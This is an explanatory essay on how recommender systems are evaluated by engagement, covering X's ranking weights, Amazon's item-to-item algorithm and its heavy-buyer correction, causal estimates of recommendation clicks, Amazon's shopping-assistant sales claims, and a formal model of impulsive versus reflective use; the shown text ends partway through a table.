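# Recommender systems and user intentions: how evaluation by engagement goes wrong, and the methods proposed to correct it

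## What recommender systems predict, and what counts as a user's intention

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a large catalogue or stream. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Amazon's product suggestions and Netflix's rows of films are also produced by recommender systems. Nobody could look through everything these services hold, so a program makes a first selection, which shapes much of what people read, watch and buy.

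Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the field to Tapestry, an email filter that Xerox PARC built in 1992, and to GroupLens, which in 1994 matched readers of online news with like-minded readers to predict how they would rate an item. Both relied on opinions that people had deliberately given. Amazon then used recommendation on a large scale with item-to-item collaborative filtering, which suggests items that buyers of a given item are also unusually likely to buy. Research has since moved from ratings to records of behaviour, which are far more plentiful because anyone who clicks, buys or keeps watching leaves one, but these records don't show why the person did so.

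### From catalogue to list

Google's *Recommendation systems overview* divides a common design into candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. Candidate generation quickly makes a rough selection. On YouTube, it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, few enough for a slower, more precise model to evaluate.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed (X, 2026), which gives an unusually open view of the whole process. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the person follows. Others come from accounts the person doesn't follow. To find these, a model converts the person's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the person's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts containing muted keywords and posts from blocked accounts.

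In the scoring stage, a larger model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining post: like, reply, repost, click, linger, follow the author, mute, block or report. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that these estimates are based on how similar people engaged with similar posts. The individual estimates are weak; by his account, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

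Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of X's code, gives the figures for one version. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the person does not follow keep 75%. Another step spaces out similar posts. From a few thousand candidates, the system selects 50 and shows 35.

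### The weighted score

Scoring produces many predictions per post, and a ranking needs a single number. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this person will take that action on this post. Each w is a weight for how much the action should count, and it is negative for actions such as blocking or reporting. The model learns the probabilities from data, while the company sets the weights.

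In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that in an early version a like counted for half a repost and a reply for 27 reposts. By August 2026 the weights had changed. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, gives them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere.

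Three invented posts show how much depends on the choice of weights. Their probabilities are larger than real ones to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The older weights are 0.5 for a like and 27 for a reply, and the example gives copying a link no weight in that set. The newer weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copy link) | Score, older weights | Score, newer weights |
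|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provocative political claim | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 1.105 (first) | 0.245 (third) |
| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.690 (second) | 0.270 (second) |
| A guide to repairing a bicycle | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.310 (third) | 0.890 (first) |

The person and the predictions are the same in both columns, but the political claim falls from the top to the bottom and the repair guide rises from the bottom to the top. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have prevented this, because the order depends on both the predicted probabilities and a decision about which actions matter.

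*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so one copied link does not equal forty likes. The weights also partly compensate for rarity. People copy links far less often than they tap "like", so the rarer action needs a larger weight to affect the ranking at all. The weights also change over time. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by early December, while the weight on a like was 0.708.

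### Engagement, retention, satisfaction, preference and intention

Everything in the weighted sum is engagement, meaning users' recorded actions on items: clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. He sees this as its great practical advantage, because the system gets feedback on every post it shows. Retention is whether people keep coming back, which companies often measure by counting daily active users. It takes longer to observe than engagement and is much harder to attribute to any one recommendation.

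Satisfaction is a person's own judgement of how the experience went, and it can differ from both engagement and retention. Someone who finds the right recipe in forty seconds and closes the app is satisfied but has barely engaged. An hour spent arguing with strangers is high engagement, but the person may regret it. A parent may open an app every day because the school posts its notices there, which is retention without much satisfaction.

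A preference is a ranking of options, such as jazz over pop or short films over long ones. It may differ between the moment of choice and later reflection. An intention is what a person is trying to do when using the service. A jazz listener who needs pop songs for a child's birthday party still prefers jazz but has a different intention, and a recommender that uses only the listener's preferences will suggest jazz for the party.

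Jannach and Zanker (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems*, where they treat intent as the reason someone is using a service now. A music listener may want to reach old favourites quickly, fill a room with background sound or discover new artists. A shopper may be comparing products, resuming yesterday's search or browsing for inspiration. They separate intent from context, which covers external circumstances such as place and time of day. Castells and Jannach write the standard recommendation problem as a function f(user, item) that returns a number for how useful the item is to the user, and the system recommends whichever item scores highest. A common extension, f(user, item, context), adds the context. Two people in the same place at the same hour can want different things, but neither function accounts for purpose unless the designer adds it.

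Jannach and Zanker reserve "intent" for short-term motives. That is a sensible limit for a technical survey, but people also bring longer purposes to these services, and the time span changes what would count as good service:

- **The intention of a visit**, such as finding a gift for an uncle who fishes. It ends with the purchase. Fishing reels on the homepage a month later are a response to a purpose that no longer exists.
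- **A lasting goal**, such as learning Spanish. It runs through many visits, including those in which the person does something else, and progress may require harder material than the person would pick when tired.
- **A wish about one's own habits**, such as watching less at night. Its object is the person's use of the service, so success shows up in the records as a fall in engagement.

Only the last of these aims necessarily conflicts with the usual measures. Good recommendations may lead a learner of Spanish to watch more, and the person shopping for a gift buys something.

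### One log entry, several intentions

Suppose a video service logs that an account played a recording of rain for three hours, starting at 22:40, with no likes, comments or searches. This log has several possible explanations.

| What the person was doing | A helpful next recommendation |
|---|---|
| Falling asleep | Another long, quiet recording at bedtime, and none at breakfast |
| Covering street noise while finishing an essay | Steady sound or instrumental music during work |
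| Settling a baby | The same recording again, kept apart from the parent's own suggestions |
| Editing a short film that needs rain | Brief, clean recordings with permission to reuse them |
| Putting on something dull in place of another late series | Nothing more that night |
| Nothing, having left the tablet running in another room | No change |

Engagement is 180 minutes in every row. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranks videos chiefly by expected watch time, and by that measure the evening was a great success even where the room was empty. Satisfaction varies from row to row. Preference is only a little more informative than engagement, since most of these people wanted rain rather than silence at that hour, which reveals almost nothing about what they would want at breakfast. Intention distinguishes the rows and determines the right-hand column.

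More data would rule out some of these intentions. If the same recording plays at the same time every night, sleep becomes more likely and the short film can be ruled out. But recordings played for a sleeping adult and for a sleeping baby could produce the same data for months. Jannach and Zanker write that a user's true intent is usually unknown, and that systems infer it from actions unless someone asks the user. They also found that researchers rarely define "intent", and that several papers treat it as equivalent to an observed interest in a topic or category. Under that definition, all six people in the table have the same intent, because they all show an interest in rain.

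### Why a search engine has an easier task

Someone who types "rain sounds for baby sleep" into a search engine rules out most other possible intentions. A recommender usually receives no such query. Castells and Jannach describe its task as retrieval from an implicit query, which the system must put together from the person's profile and perhaps their situation. They add that recommendation tends to push items at people, whereas search responds to a request.

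The difference is one of degree, since a query of just "rain sounds" leaves nearly every row open, but it still matters for correcting mistakes. A searcher can compare the results with the words they typed and, if they don't match, type something else. A person looking at a poor feed made no request that they or the company could compare it with. The search term also constrains the company's results fairly tightly, Narayanan notes, while a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends.

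Services such as Netflix, Spotify and Amazon partly make up for the missing query by showing several lists on one page, each for a different possible purpose, and letting the person choose. This works on a television screen or an online shop's front page, but it is harder in a feed that presents one video at a time.

### Revealed preference and Goodhart's law

Using behaviour in place of the missing query relies on revealed preference, the assumption from economics that people's choices show what they want. There are good reasons to use it. Choosing takes time or money, whereas answering a survey takes almost no effort, and the answers may be flattering. Behaviour is also recorded for every item and every user, and a company that wants happy customers in a year has no direct way to work out which post to show someone now.

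But a choice shows what a person wants only if they chose for themselves, knew what they were choosing, and had the thing they wanted among the options. Recommenders make the last condition especially doubtful, because the system picks the options and people pay more attention to those at the top. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) lists ordinary cases in which people engage with an item without necessarily valuing it, such as replying because they are angry, clicking to find out what something is, or watching addictive videos out of temptation. Temptation has received the most theoretical attention, in formal models of impulsive choice. Castells and Jannach point out that buying an item does not prove that the buyer liked it, and that most records of this kind contain no negative entries, so an item that someone rejected looks the same as one they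 never saw.

Behaviour is still evidence of what users value, and some actions are stronger evidence than others. Milli and colleagues tried to estimate how much stronger, using data from millions of Twitter users. They treated a click on "See less often" as a sign that the user did not value a tweet, and inferred from it what other actions implied. They found that a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. The formula Twitter published two years later gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. Weights also correct for how rare an action is, so the two scales are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a ranking formula can reflect priorities other than a post's value to its reader.

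Even a fairly good proxy metric, a quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters, tends to measure that outcome less well once it becomes a target. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a recommender it can happen in two ways. The first occurs even if nobody behaves badly. If each post's score equals its real value to the person plus some error, then the post with the highest score out of a thousand will probably have a large error in its favour, and that error tends to grow as the number of posts increases. A proxy that is accurate on average can therefore mislead at the top of the list, which is the part people see.

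The other way is that people who make posts and videos learn what the formula rewards. Narayanan recounts that YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, and that misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread until the company switched to watch time. X now has a similar problem with posts written to attract replies. According to Mick, the company now labels these posts, and it says that predicted replies no longer count towards their ranking. One switch is missing from the public code, so the penalty may not be active yet.

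### Three ways to evaluate a recommender

Offline evaluation tests a system on stored records, typically by hiding some of each person's past actions and checking how well the system predicts them. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users of a live system to one of two versions and compares what the two groups do. The third method is to ask people, in a survey or interview, what they wanted and whether they got it.

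Even research on users' intentions relies heavily on stored records. Jannach and Zanker reviewed 85 papers on recommenders that aim to account for users' intent and found a very strong focus on offline experiments, with prediction accuracy as the main measure of success.

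## Amazon's record: what its engineers learned and what outsiders measured

Since the 1990s, Amazon has used records of what people bought to recommend products. A purchase looks like better evidence of what someone wants than a click or a like, because it costs money, so Amazon is a favourable case for recommending from behaviour. It is also unusually well documented. Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York, who worked on the system, described it in a 2003 paper. Smith and Linden reviewed its successes and mistakes in *Two Decades of Recommender Systems at Amazon.com* (2017). Outside researchers have estimated how much of the traffic from Amazon's recommendations would have happened without them.

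### Relating products instead of people

GroupLens and other early systems looked for people with similar tastes. At Amazon's size, that meant comparing each visitor's purchases with those of every other customer while the visitor waited for the page. Linden and colleagues related products to one another instead, and did most of the work in advance:

1. For each item X, the program lists the customers who bought it.
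2. It goes through their other purchases and counts how many of them also bought each other item, Y.
3. It compares each count with the number expected if buying X had nothing to do with buying Y.
4. It saves the items that most exceed their expected counts as the "related items" for X.
5. When a customer visits, it looks up the related items for each of that person's recent purchases, combines the lists, removes anything the person already has and shows the items with the highest scores.

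Someone who has bought a tent and a camping stove may see a sleeping bag because it appears on both products' lists of related items. Most products have few buyers, so finding related products takes far fewer lookups than finding similar customers. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, a company account, the engineers could update every product's list daily, even on the computers of the early 2000s.

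The third step matters most. If the program used raw counts, a few bestsellers would head every list, because buyers of almost anything are fairly likely to have bought them too. Amazon Science gives Harry Potter books and rubbish bags as examples. The program therefore has to estimate how many buyers of X would have bought Y anyway, and for years Amazon's estimate was too low.

### The heavy-buyer error

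The original baseline was the average customer. If 3% of all customers had bought Y, the engineers expected 3 of every 100 buyers of X to have bought Y by chance, and treated any number above 3 as a sign that the two products were related.

But frequent buyers are overrepresented among the buyers of X. Smith and Linden point out that a customer with 1,000 purchases is about 50 times as likely to be among the buyers of a given item as a customer with 20. Frequent buyers are also more likely to have bought Y, so almost any two products will look related on this measure.

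Their correction treats every purchase a customer has made as another chance to have bought Y. For a customer c, the chance of having bought Y at least once is:

1 − (1 − P_Y)^|c|

P_Y is the probability that a purchase picked at random from all Amazon purchases is a purchase of Y, and |c| is the number of purchases other than X that buyer c has made. The chance that any one of those purchases is not Y is 1 − P_Y, so the chance that none of them is Y is (1 − P_Y)^|c|. The chance that at least one is Y is therefore 1 − (1 − P_Y)^|c|. The sum of these chances over all buyers of X is the expected number who would have bought Y by coincidence.

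Suppose one purchase in a thousand is of Y, so P_Y = 0.001, and X has 100 buyers, 90 light and 10 heavy.

| Buyers of X | Number | Other purchases each | Chance of having bought Y | Expected buyers of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light buyers | 90 | 20 | 2% | 1.8 |
| Heavy buyers | 10 | 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| All | 100 | | | 8.1 |

If 8 of the 100 bought Y, the old baseline of 3 makes the products look strongly related, because buyers of X bought Y more than two and a half times as often as expected. The corrected baseline is about 8, so there is no sign of a relationship. The ten heavy buyers account for most of the apparent link, and they would produce similar links between X and thousands of other products.

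According to Amazon Science, the company took several years after the 2003 paper to find and correct this flaw. Smith calls the result a "large improvement" in recommendation quality, but the account includes no figure. The flaw may have been hard to spot from sales because heavy buyers are more likely than other customers to buy whatever the site suggests.

Even with a good baseline, the related items still have to be ranked. Let N be the number of X's buyers who bought Y, and let E be the expected number. Smith and Linden compare several ways of combining N and E, and an example with invented figures shows why the choice matters.

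| Item Y | N | E | N − E | N ÷ E | (N − E) ÷ √E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bestseller | 500 | 400 | 100 (first) | 1.25 | 5.0 |
| A useful accessory | 60 | 10 | 50 | 6 | 15.8 (first) |
| An obscure item | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 20 (first) | 6.0 |

The simple difference favours popular products, while the ratio favours rare ones, where two purchases may be a coincidence. Dividing the difference by the square root of E balances the two, and Smith and Linden offer it as one reasonable choice. In their experience, no single score works best everywhere, and the final test is whether customers find the recommendations useful. They would judge that mostly from behaviour, by running live experiments and feeding what people liked, clicked and bought back into the system.

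### What a purchase leaves out

Even when a calculation correctly shows which products go together, the reason for a purchase can be unclear. Smith and Linden found that people tend to look at and buy similar things when shopping for books and music, but that what they look at and what they buy can be very different for expensive goods. Someone choosing a television looks at many televisions but buys only one, and is likely to buy a wall mount or a disc player at about the same time. Viewing records therefore link a television to other televisions, while purchase records link it to accessories. The better record to use depends on whether the shopper is still choosing a television or has already chosen one and needs accessories.

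Some purchases reveal very little about the customer. Amazon's engineers learned that one book could support dozens of good recommendations, whereas a stapler or a pair of socks supported almost none. The system could suggest a tape dispenser or more underwear, and the customer might buy it, but neither suggestion would be based on much knowledge of the person. Smith and Linden write that Amazon had to develop ways to learn which purchases to ignore. Adding accurate purchase data can therefore make recommendations worse.

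Purchases also go out of date at different rates. A book about sailing probably reflects an interest that will last for years. Someone who buys a dishwasher repair kit may fix the machine within days and have no use for another kit. A baby rattle remains informative, but it implies different needs as the child grows. Four years later, the same family may want a balance bike, and suggesting bottles would be a mistake. Timing also matters in matching products. Two books bought on the same day are more likely to be related than two bought five months apart, and people usually buy a memory card after a camera, so a purchase of the card is a poor reason to suggest a camera. Amazon's Prime Video team ran into the problem of timing again when its first neural network did worse than a list of recent bestsellers.

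The customer bought the repair kit for a need on one visit and the sailing book out of a lasting interest, but the purchase log records both in the same way. The system can learn from other customers' purchases that people rarely buy two repair kits, though this customer may be an exception. Several people may also share an account, which Amazon Science lists among the problems the company later researched.

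Smith and Linden advise making recommendations narrow when someone is clearly looking for something specific, so that the person finds it quickly, and varied when the intention is unclear, to help the person discover things. A shopper who has compared five dishwasher pumps in ten minutes should see pumps, while one who opens the homepage without searching might see a novel, a garden tool and a board game.

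The rule makes sense for the shopper, but it depends on judging how clear the intention is, which a system usually has to infer from the same incomplete behaviour. The rule can also conflict with immediate sales. Smith and Linden observe that recommending another book to a heavy reader will often produce a purchase, but the reader might gain more over time from discovering an unfamiliar kind of product. They say finding the balance takes experiments and a desire to optimise for the long term, and they give no formula for it.

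### Linden's argument about metrics and fake crowds

Linden has since developed that last point into a general criticism of how companies run recommenders. His book on the subject, *Algorithms and Misinformation*, did not find a publisher, but he posted much of it on his blog. His main claim, in *Book excerpt* (2023), is that blaming "the algorithm" hides the role of the people who tune it. Engineers keep adjusting a recommender to raise whatever metric their managers reward, so over the years that metric determines what people see.

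He gives an example from his time at Amazon, when the team had to decide how often to recommend newly published books. Ranking books by how likely customers were to buy them favoured older books. But customers were much less likely to have heard of a new release, even one by an author they liked, so a recommendation could tell them about a book they did not know. The same software could help people discover books or maximise that day's sales, and the team had to choose between the two.

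Linden argues that short-term metrics mislead companies because the benefits they measure arrive before the harm. He describes companies that judge marketing teams by how many people click on their emails, which gives the teams a reason to send as much email as possible. Clicks rise, but annoyed customers begin to mark the messages as spam, and eventually the company may lose the ability to reach them. A test that ends before this happens would make sending more email look better. He argues that recommenders fail in the same way. Ranking by clicks brings sensational or deceptive items to the top, and by the time people leave in disgust, the company may not connect their departure to the ranking. He thinks this can happen without bad intentions, because repeated A/B tests against a poor metric can gradually make a service worse.

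The other half of Linden's argument is about fake accounts. Recommenders treat purchases, ratings, clicks and likes as votes, and combining many votes is useful only if they come from real people acting independently. A seller can cheaply break that condition. In his example, the seller of a poor flashlight pays hundreds of people to give it five stars on Amazon. If Amazon's search and recommendation systems count those ratings, they show the flashlight to more shoppers, some of whom buy it.

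Those later purchases are real, which makes the damage hard to undo. Linden makes the same point about social media, where fake accounts make a new post look popular and real people then spread it. For Amazon, this weakens the argument that purchases are trustworthy because they cost money. The shoppers paid for the flashlight because of a false rating, so their purchases are weak evidence that they wanted a bad one. Removing the fake ratings would leave those purchases in the record.

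The two problems reinforce each other. In *My book, Algorithms and Misinformation* (2024), Linden notes that fake accounts raise engagement figures, so a team that removes them appears to have made the service less popular. He proposes that recommenders learn only from accounts that have earned trust and ignore new or doubtful ones, even if many belong to honest people. He accepts these mistakes as long as the recommendations don't get noticeably worse. Honest newcomers would still be at a disadvantage, because their tastes would not count until the company trusted them.

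Linden also wants companies to run longer experiments, develop measures that approximate long-term retention and growth, and replace any measure that people learn to exploit. He adds that tracking several measures at once makes it easier to notice when someone is gaming one of them.

Linden groups Amazon with Facebook and Twitter as companies that should learn from Google, YouTube, Netflix, Wikipedia and Spotify. He offers less evidence about Amazon than about some of the other companies. He describes a trade in fake reviews and recalls one design choice, but he does not measure how much fake reviews distort Amazon's recommendations or show that better metrics would raise its profits. The best support for his claim about long-term metrics comes from experiments at other companies.

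Linden also has an interest in the conclusion. He describes himself as the inventor of Amazon's recommendation algorithm, though the 2003 paper has three authors, and he blames the tuning rather than the algorithm itself. He was also trying to sell a book that promised solutions. But he is criticising a former employer and the kind of system that made his reputation, and his account of how teams follow their metrics comes from having worked in such teams.

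Linden claims that companies earn more when they treat users well. If that were always true, Amazon would have every reason to fix its recommendations without outside pressure. He replies that executives often overlook slow losses, and he concedes that some companies may need a push if customers have nowhere else to go, so he recommends stronger antitrust enforcement. The US government has pursued an antitrust case against Amazon since 2023. A lack of alternatives also makes retention a less reliable metric, since people may keep returning to a dominant shop because it is the easiest place to buy things, even while its recommendations get worse.

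### How many clicks would have happened anyway?

A recommender choosing between new and old books may suggest an older one that the customer was already going to buy. The company can then credit the recommendation with a sale that would have happened anyway. An estimate of the recommender's value has to exclude such sales, or at least treat them separately.

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to separate the two kinds of activity on Amazon. They used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014 for 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar in Internet Explorer and agreed to share their history. The records included 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for the type of link a visitor followed, so the researchers could tell a click on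 a recommendation from a search or other direct visit.

By a simple count of these codes, about 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations, and for shoes and clothing the share was over half. But the recommendations did not cause all of these visits, because the people who click would often have gone to the same page by another route. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone shopping for winter gloves who sees a hat recommended beside them. That person may well have wanted a hat too and would have searched for one, so the recommendation only saved them a search.

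A causal click is one that would not have happened without the recommendation, while a convenience click leads to a product the user would have visited anyway. The two look identical in the log because Amazon recommends products together when the same people tend to want them.

The ideal test would randomly hide recommendations from some customers. Without access to such an experiment, the researchers looked for days when traffic to one product surged while direct traffic to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. They assumed that steady direct traffic meant steady underlying demand for the recommended products, so any extra clicks on the recommendations must have come from the extra exposure. A television appearance, for example, might send many people to an author's new book. If interest in the author's older books also rises, the case is unsuitable, because some of those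 people would have looked for the older books anyway.

The estimator is a simple division:

causal click rate = increase in recommendation clicks ÷ increase in visits to the page

Suppose a page normally gets 200 direct visits a day, and visitors click on its recommendations 20 times. The apparent click rate is 10%. One day, direct visits rise to 1,200 and recommendation clicks rise to 50. The extra 1,000 visits produced 30 extra clicks, so the causal rate is 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause about 6 of the 20 clicks on a normal day. The other 14 come from people who were already interested in the recommended products and would probably have reached them some other way.

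To find real cases, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when a product received at least five times its typical daily visits, five times the previous day's visits and five times the average of the past week. They also required at least ten different visitors and enough traffic on the surrounding days. They found 4,774 surges affecting 4,126 products. For their main estimate, they kept only the 4,314 surges for which direct visits to each recommended product had varied by no more than 30% of the size of the surge.

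In this sample, the causal click rate was about 3%. Only about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations were causal, and the researchers conclude that at least 75% would probably have happened without the recommendations. For e-books and toys, the apparent click rate was above 15%, while the causal rate was 5% or lower.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The estimate depends on the assumption that steady direct visits mean steady demand. This assumption can be wrong without the records showing it. Suppose a television interview makes people want all of an author's books. They go to the page for the new one, see the older ones recommended and click. Because the links are there, nobody needs to search for the older books, and direct visits to them stay flat. The method counts these clicks as causal even though the viewers would have searched for the books without the links. Such errors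 would make the true causal share smaller than the estimated quarter.

Other choices push the estimate in the opposite direction. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that strictly requiring steady demand tends to select pages whose recommendations few people want, which lowers the causal rate, so they chose a middle setting. Even without this requirement, when some surges clearly affected both products, the rate was only about 4%. This suggests the result does not depend on the exact setting, but the "at least 75%" figure rests on the model's assumptions and is not a proven minimum.

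The surges were also unrepresentative, because they involved relatively popular products, a disproportionate number of e-books, and more visitors than usual with a strong interest in the product's category. Strictly, the estimate applies only to the people who took part in the surges. Price cuts could also have distorted the estimate by making the recommended products look expensive, but the researchers found no noticeable price change in 30 products they checked by hand. Leaving out the holiday season did not significantly change the estimate.

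They studied one type of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought", which showed the same items to every visitor. Personalised recommendations might cause a larger or smaller share of the clicks they receive. The data are also more than a decade old, and customers using today's mobile app may have different habits from those using Internet Explorer in 2013.

An experiment on another site supports the general size of this result. If the one-quarter share holds for all recommendation traffic, recommenders caused roughly 8% of product-page visits. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a 2012 experiment by Belluf, Xavier and Giglio, who randomly assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site to see recommendations or not. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. The match may be partly luck, because the sites differed and Sharma and colleagues had to extend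 their result from one kind of recommendation to all kinds. Still, both figures are far below the 30% that comes from counting clicks.

Even a perfect causal estimate would not show whether recommendations helped anyone. Sharma and colleagues measured page views and could not reliably identify purchases in their data. They acknowledged that their focus on traffic overlooked other functions of a recommender. A convenience click can be what a shopper wants, because someone buying gloves reaches the hat in one click instead of typing a search, but the causal estimate does not count the time saved. If another shopper buys gloves, clicks through twenty pages of scarves and regrets the wasted half hour, the estimate counts all those page views in the recommender's favour because the recommendations caused them.

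The causal effect of a recommendation therefore measures influence better than a raw click count does, but it does not measure satisfaction. It is most useful for judging discovery, where the aim is to help people find things they would otherwise have missed. For a shopper who already knows what they need, a good recommender might cause fewer page views by ending the search sooner.

### Sales claims for Amazon's shopping assistant

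Amazon now also recommends products through a conversational assistant, which it launched as a trial in February 2024 under the name Rufus. Its successor is Alexa for Shopping, and the Japanese version took that name in November 2026, according to AiSeek's *Amazon renames shopping AI in Japan* (2026). Amazon has used language models to infer shopping intentions from behaviour, but shoppers can tell the assistant their intentions directly, such as finding a coat warm enough for winter. This gives the assistant much of the information missing from a purchase record.

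Amazon's public evidence for the assistant is still about use and sales. The 2025 claims appear in a Fortune article, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025). The trade publication PPC Land gives a later sales figure for the whole of that year. The most recent claims, from October 2026, appear in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

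| Amazon's claim | Period | Comparison behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Users are 60% more likely to complete a purchase | 2025 | Users with non-users |
| Over $10 billion a year in incremental sales | 2025 forecast | Actual sales with an estimate of sales without the assistant |
| $12 billion in incremental sales | 2025 | The same kind of estimate |
| Over 400 million users, with interactions up 570% | Year to autumn 2026 | Use now with use a year earlier |
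| US users spend 50% more per order | 2026 | Users with non-users |

The 60% and 50% figures do not show what the assistant caused. People choose whether to use it, and someone with a question about running shoes is probably closer to buying a pair than someone glancing at the homepage. The whole 60% gap could appear even if the assistant had no effect. In an invented example, 200 of 900 visits are by people who came to buy something, and 40% of these visits end in a purchase. The other 700 are by people who are browsing, and 4% of these end in a purchase. The assistant changes neither rate, but people who came to buy are enough more likely to open it to produce the gap.

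| Reason for the visit | With the assistant | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| To buy something | 100 visits, 40 purchases | 100 visits, 40 purchases |
| To browse | 200 visits, 8 purchases | 500 visits, 20 purchases |
| All visits | 300 visits, 48 purchases (16%) | 600 visits, 60 purchases (10%) |

Within each row the assistant makes no difference, yet overall its users are 60% more likely to buy. This resembles the heavy-buyer error, in which buyers of X seemed drawn to Y because they bought more of everything. The gap in spending per order could have a similar explanation, since people may be more likely to ask for advice about a television than about toothpaste.

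The "incremental" figures are different, because the word means sales that would not otherwise have happened. They could rest on a sound comparison. Smith of Fortune reports that Amazon bases the $10 billion on an internal measure called "downstream impact", which tracks purchases following an interaction with Rufus over a rolling seven-day period. This window sensibly includes people who take time to decide, but it can also include people who had already decided. Someone who asks Rufus about a coat on Monday and buys it on Thursday might have bought it anyway, and a longer window would not help to determine whether they would have.

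To settle the matter, Amazon would need to estimate what sales would have been without the assistant, and the best way to do that is to withhold the assistant from a random group of customers. Amazon has the means to do this, since its Weblab group, which Brent Smith went on to lead, runs large-scale A/B tests, according to Amazon Science. The company may have used such tests in its estimate, but neither chief executive Andy Jassy's remarks nor Fortune's description of the measure mentions a control group. PPC Land notes that calculating the $12 billion involves assumptions.

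A helpful assistant could have an effect as large as the claimed total. Amazon's revenue outside cloud computing was about $147 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so $10 billion a year would be less than 2% of the annual equivalent. The published comparisons don't establish that the effect is that large. Sharma and colleagues' result doesn't justify discounting the figure by 75% either, because they studied a different product in a different period.

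Amazon also has commercial reasons to present the assistant favourably. Constantin reports that Amazon had recently blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from its site, and that Jassy expects Alexa for Shopping to become the main agent people use to shop there. According to internal planning documents that Smith cites from Business Insider, Amazon projected over $700 million in operating profit from Rufus in 2025, including money from advertisements inside its answers. A shopper who explains exactly what they need may get an answer that also serves an advertiser.

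None of the published figures measures how often people found the right product, returned it or regretted buying it. More interactions could mean that shoppers find the answers useful, or that they have to ask again. Higher spending is equally ambiguous. AiSeek describes a feature of the assistant that shows a product's price over the past 90 days, which a shopper can use to decide that today's price is too high. If the shopper waits and pays less, the assistant has done what they wanted, but the spending figure is lower.

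## Formal models of why behaviour misleads about what people want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a company that records everything its users do, ignores profit and wants only to make them happy. They show that such a company can still make its users worse off. Even a randomised test of Amazon's assistant would leave this problem in place.

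One example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

### Two decision-makers in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides a user into System 1, which reacts on impulse to whatever is on the screen, and System 2, which thinks ahead. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. With probability p, called the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to System 1 and the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise System 2 decides whether to stay.

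After each item, System 2 still wants more with probability q and has had enough for this visit with probability 1 − q. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v on average. W is the value of what the person could otherwise be doing in the time one item takes.

A visit therefore has a wanted part and an overrun. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the person gains v − W on each. The overrun happens because System 1 keeps going after System 2 has had enough. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the person W, because they get nothing from it and give up the alternative. Adding the two parts gives:

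T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T is the expected session length, the model's measure of engagement. S is the expected utility of the visit to the person, as System 2 judges it. System 2 can foresee the overrun, so if S would be negative, the person doesn't open the app and both T and S are zero. The company can observe T but not S.

When p is zero, there is no overrun, and if q rises, sessions get longer because people want more of what they are seeing. Revealed preference is then a sensible assumption. When p is above zero, the overrun adds to T and subtracts from S.

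### When longer sessions help and when they hurt

Suppose W is 1 and a feed starts with p = 0, q = 0.8 and v = 2. The company can change the feed in several ways.

| Feed | p | q | v | Session length T | Utility S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.833 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
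| Better content | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 10 | 11 |

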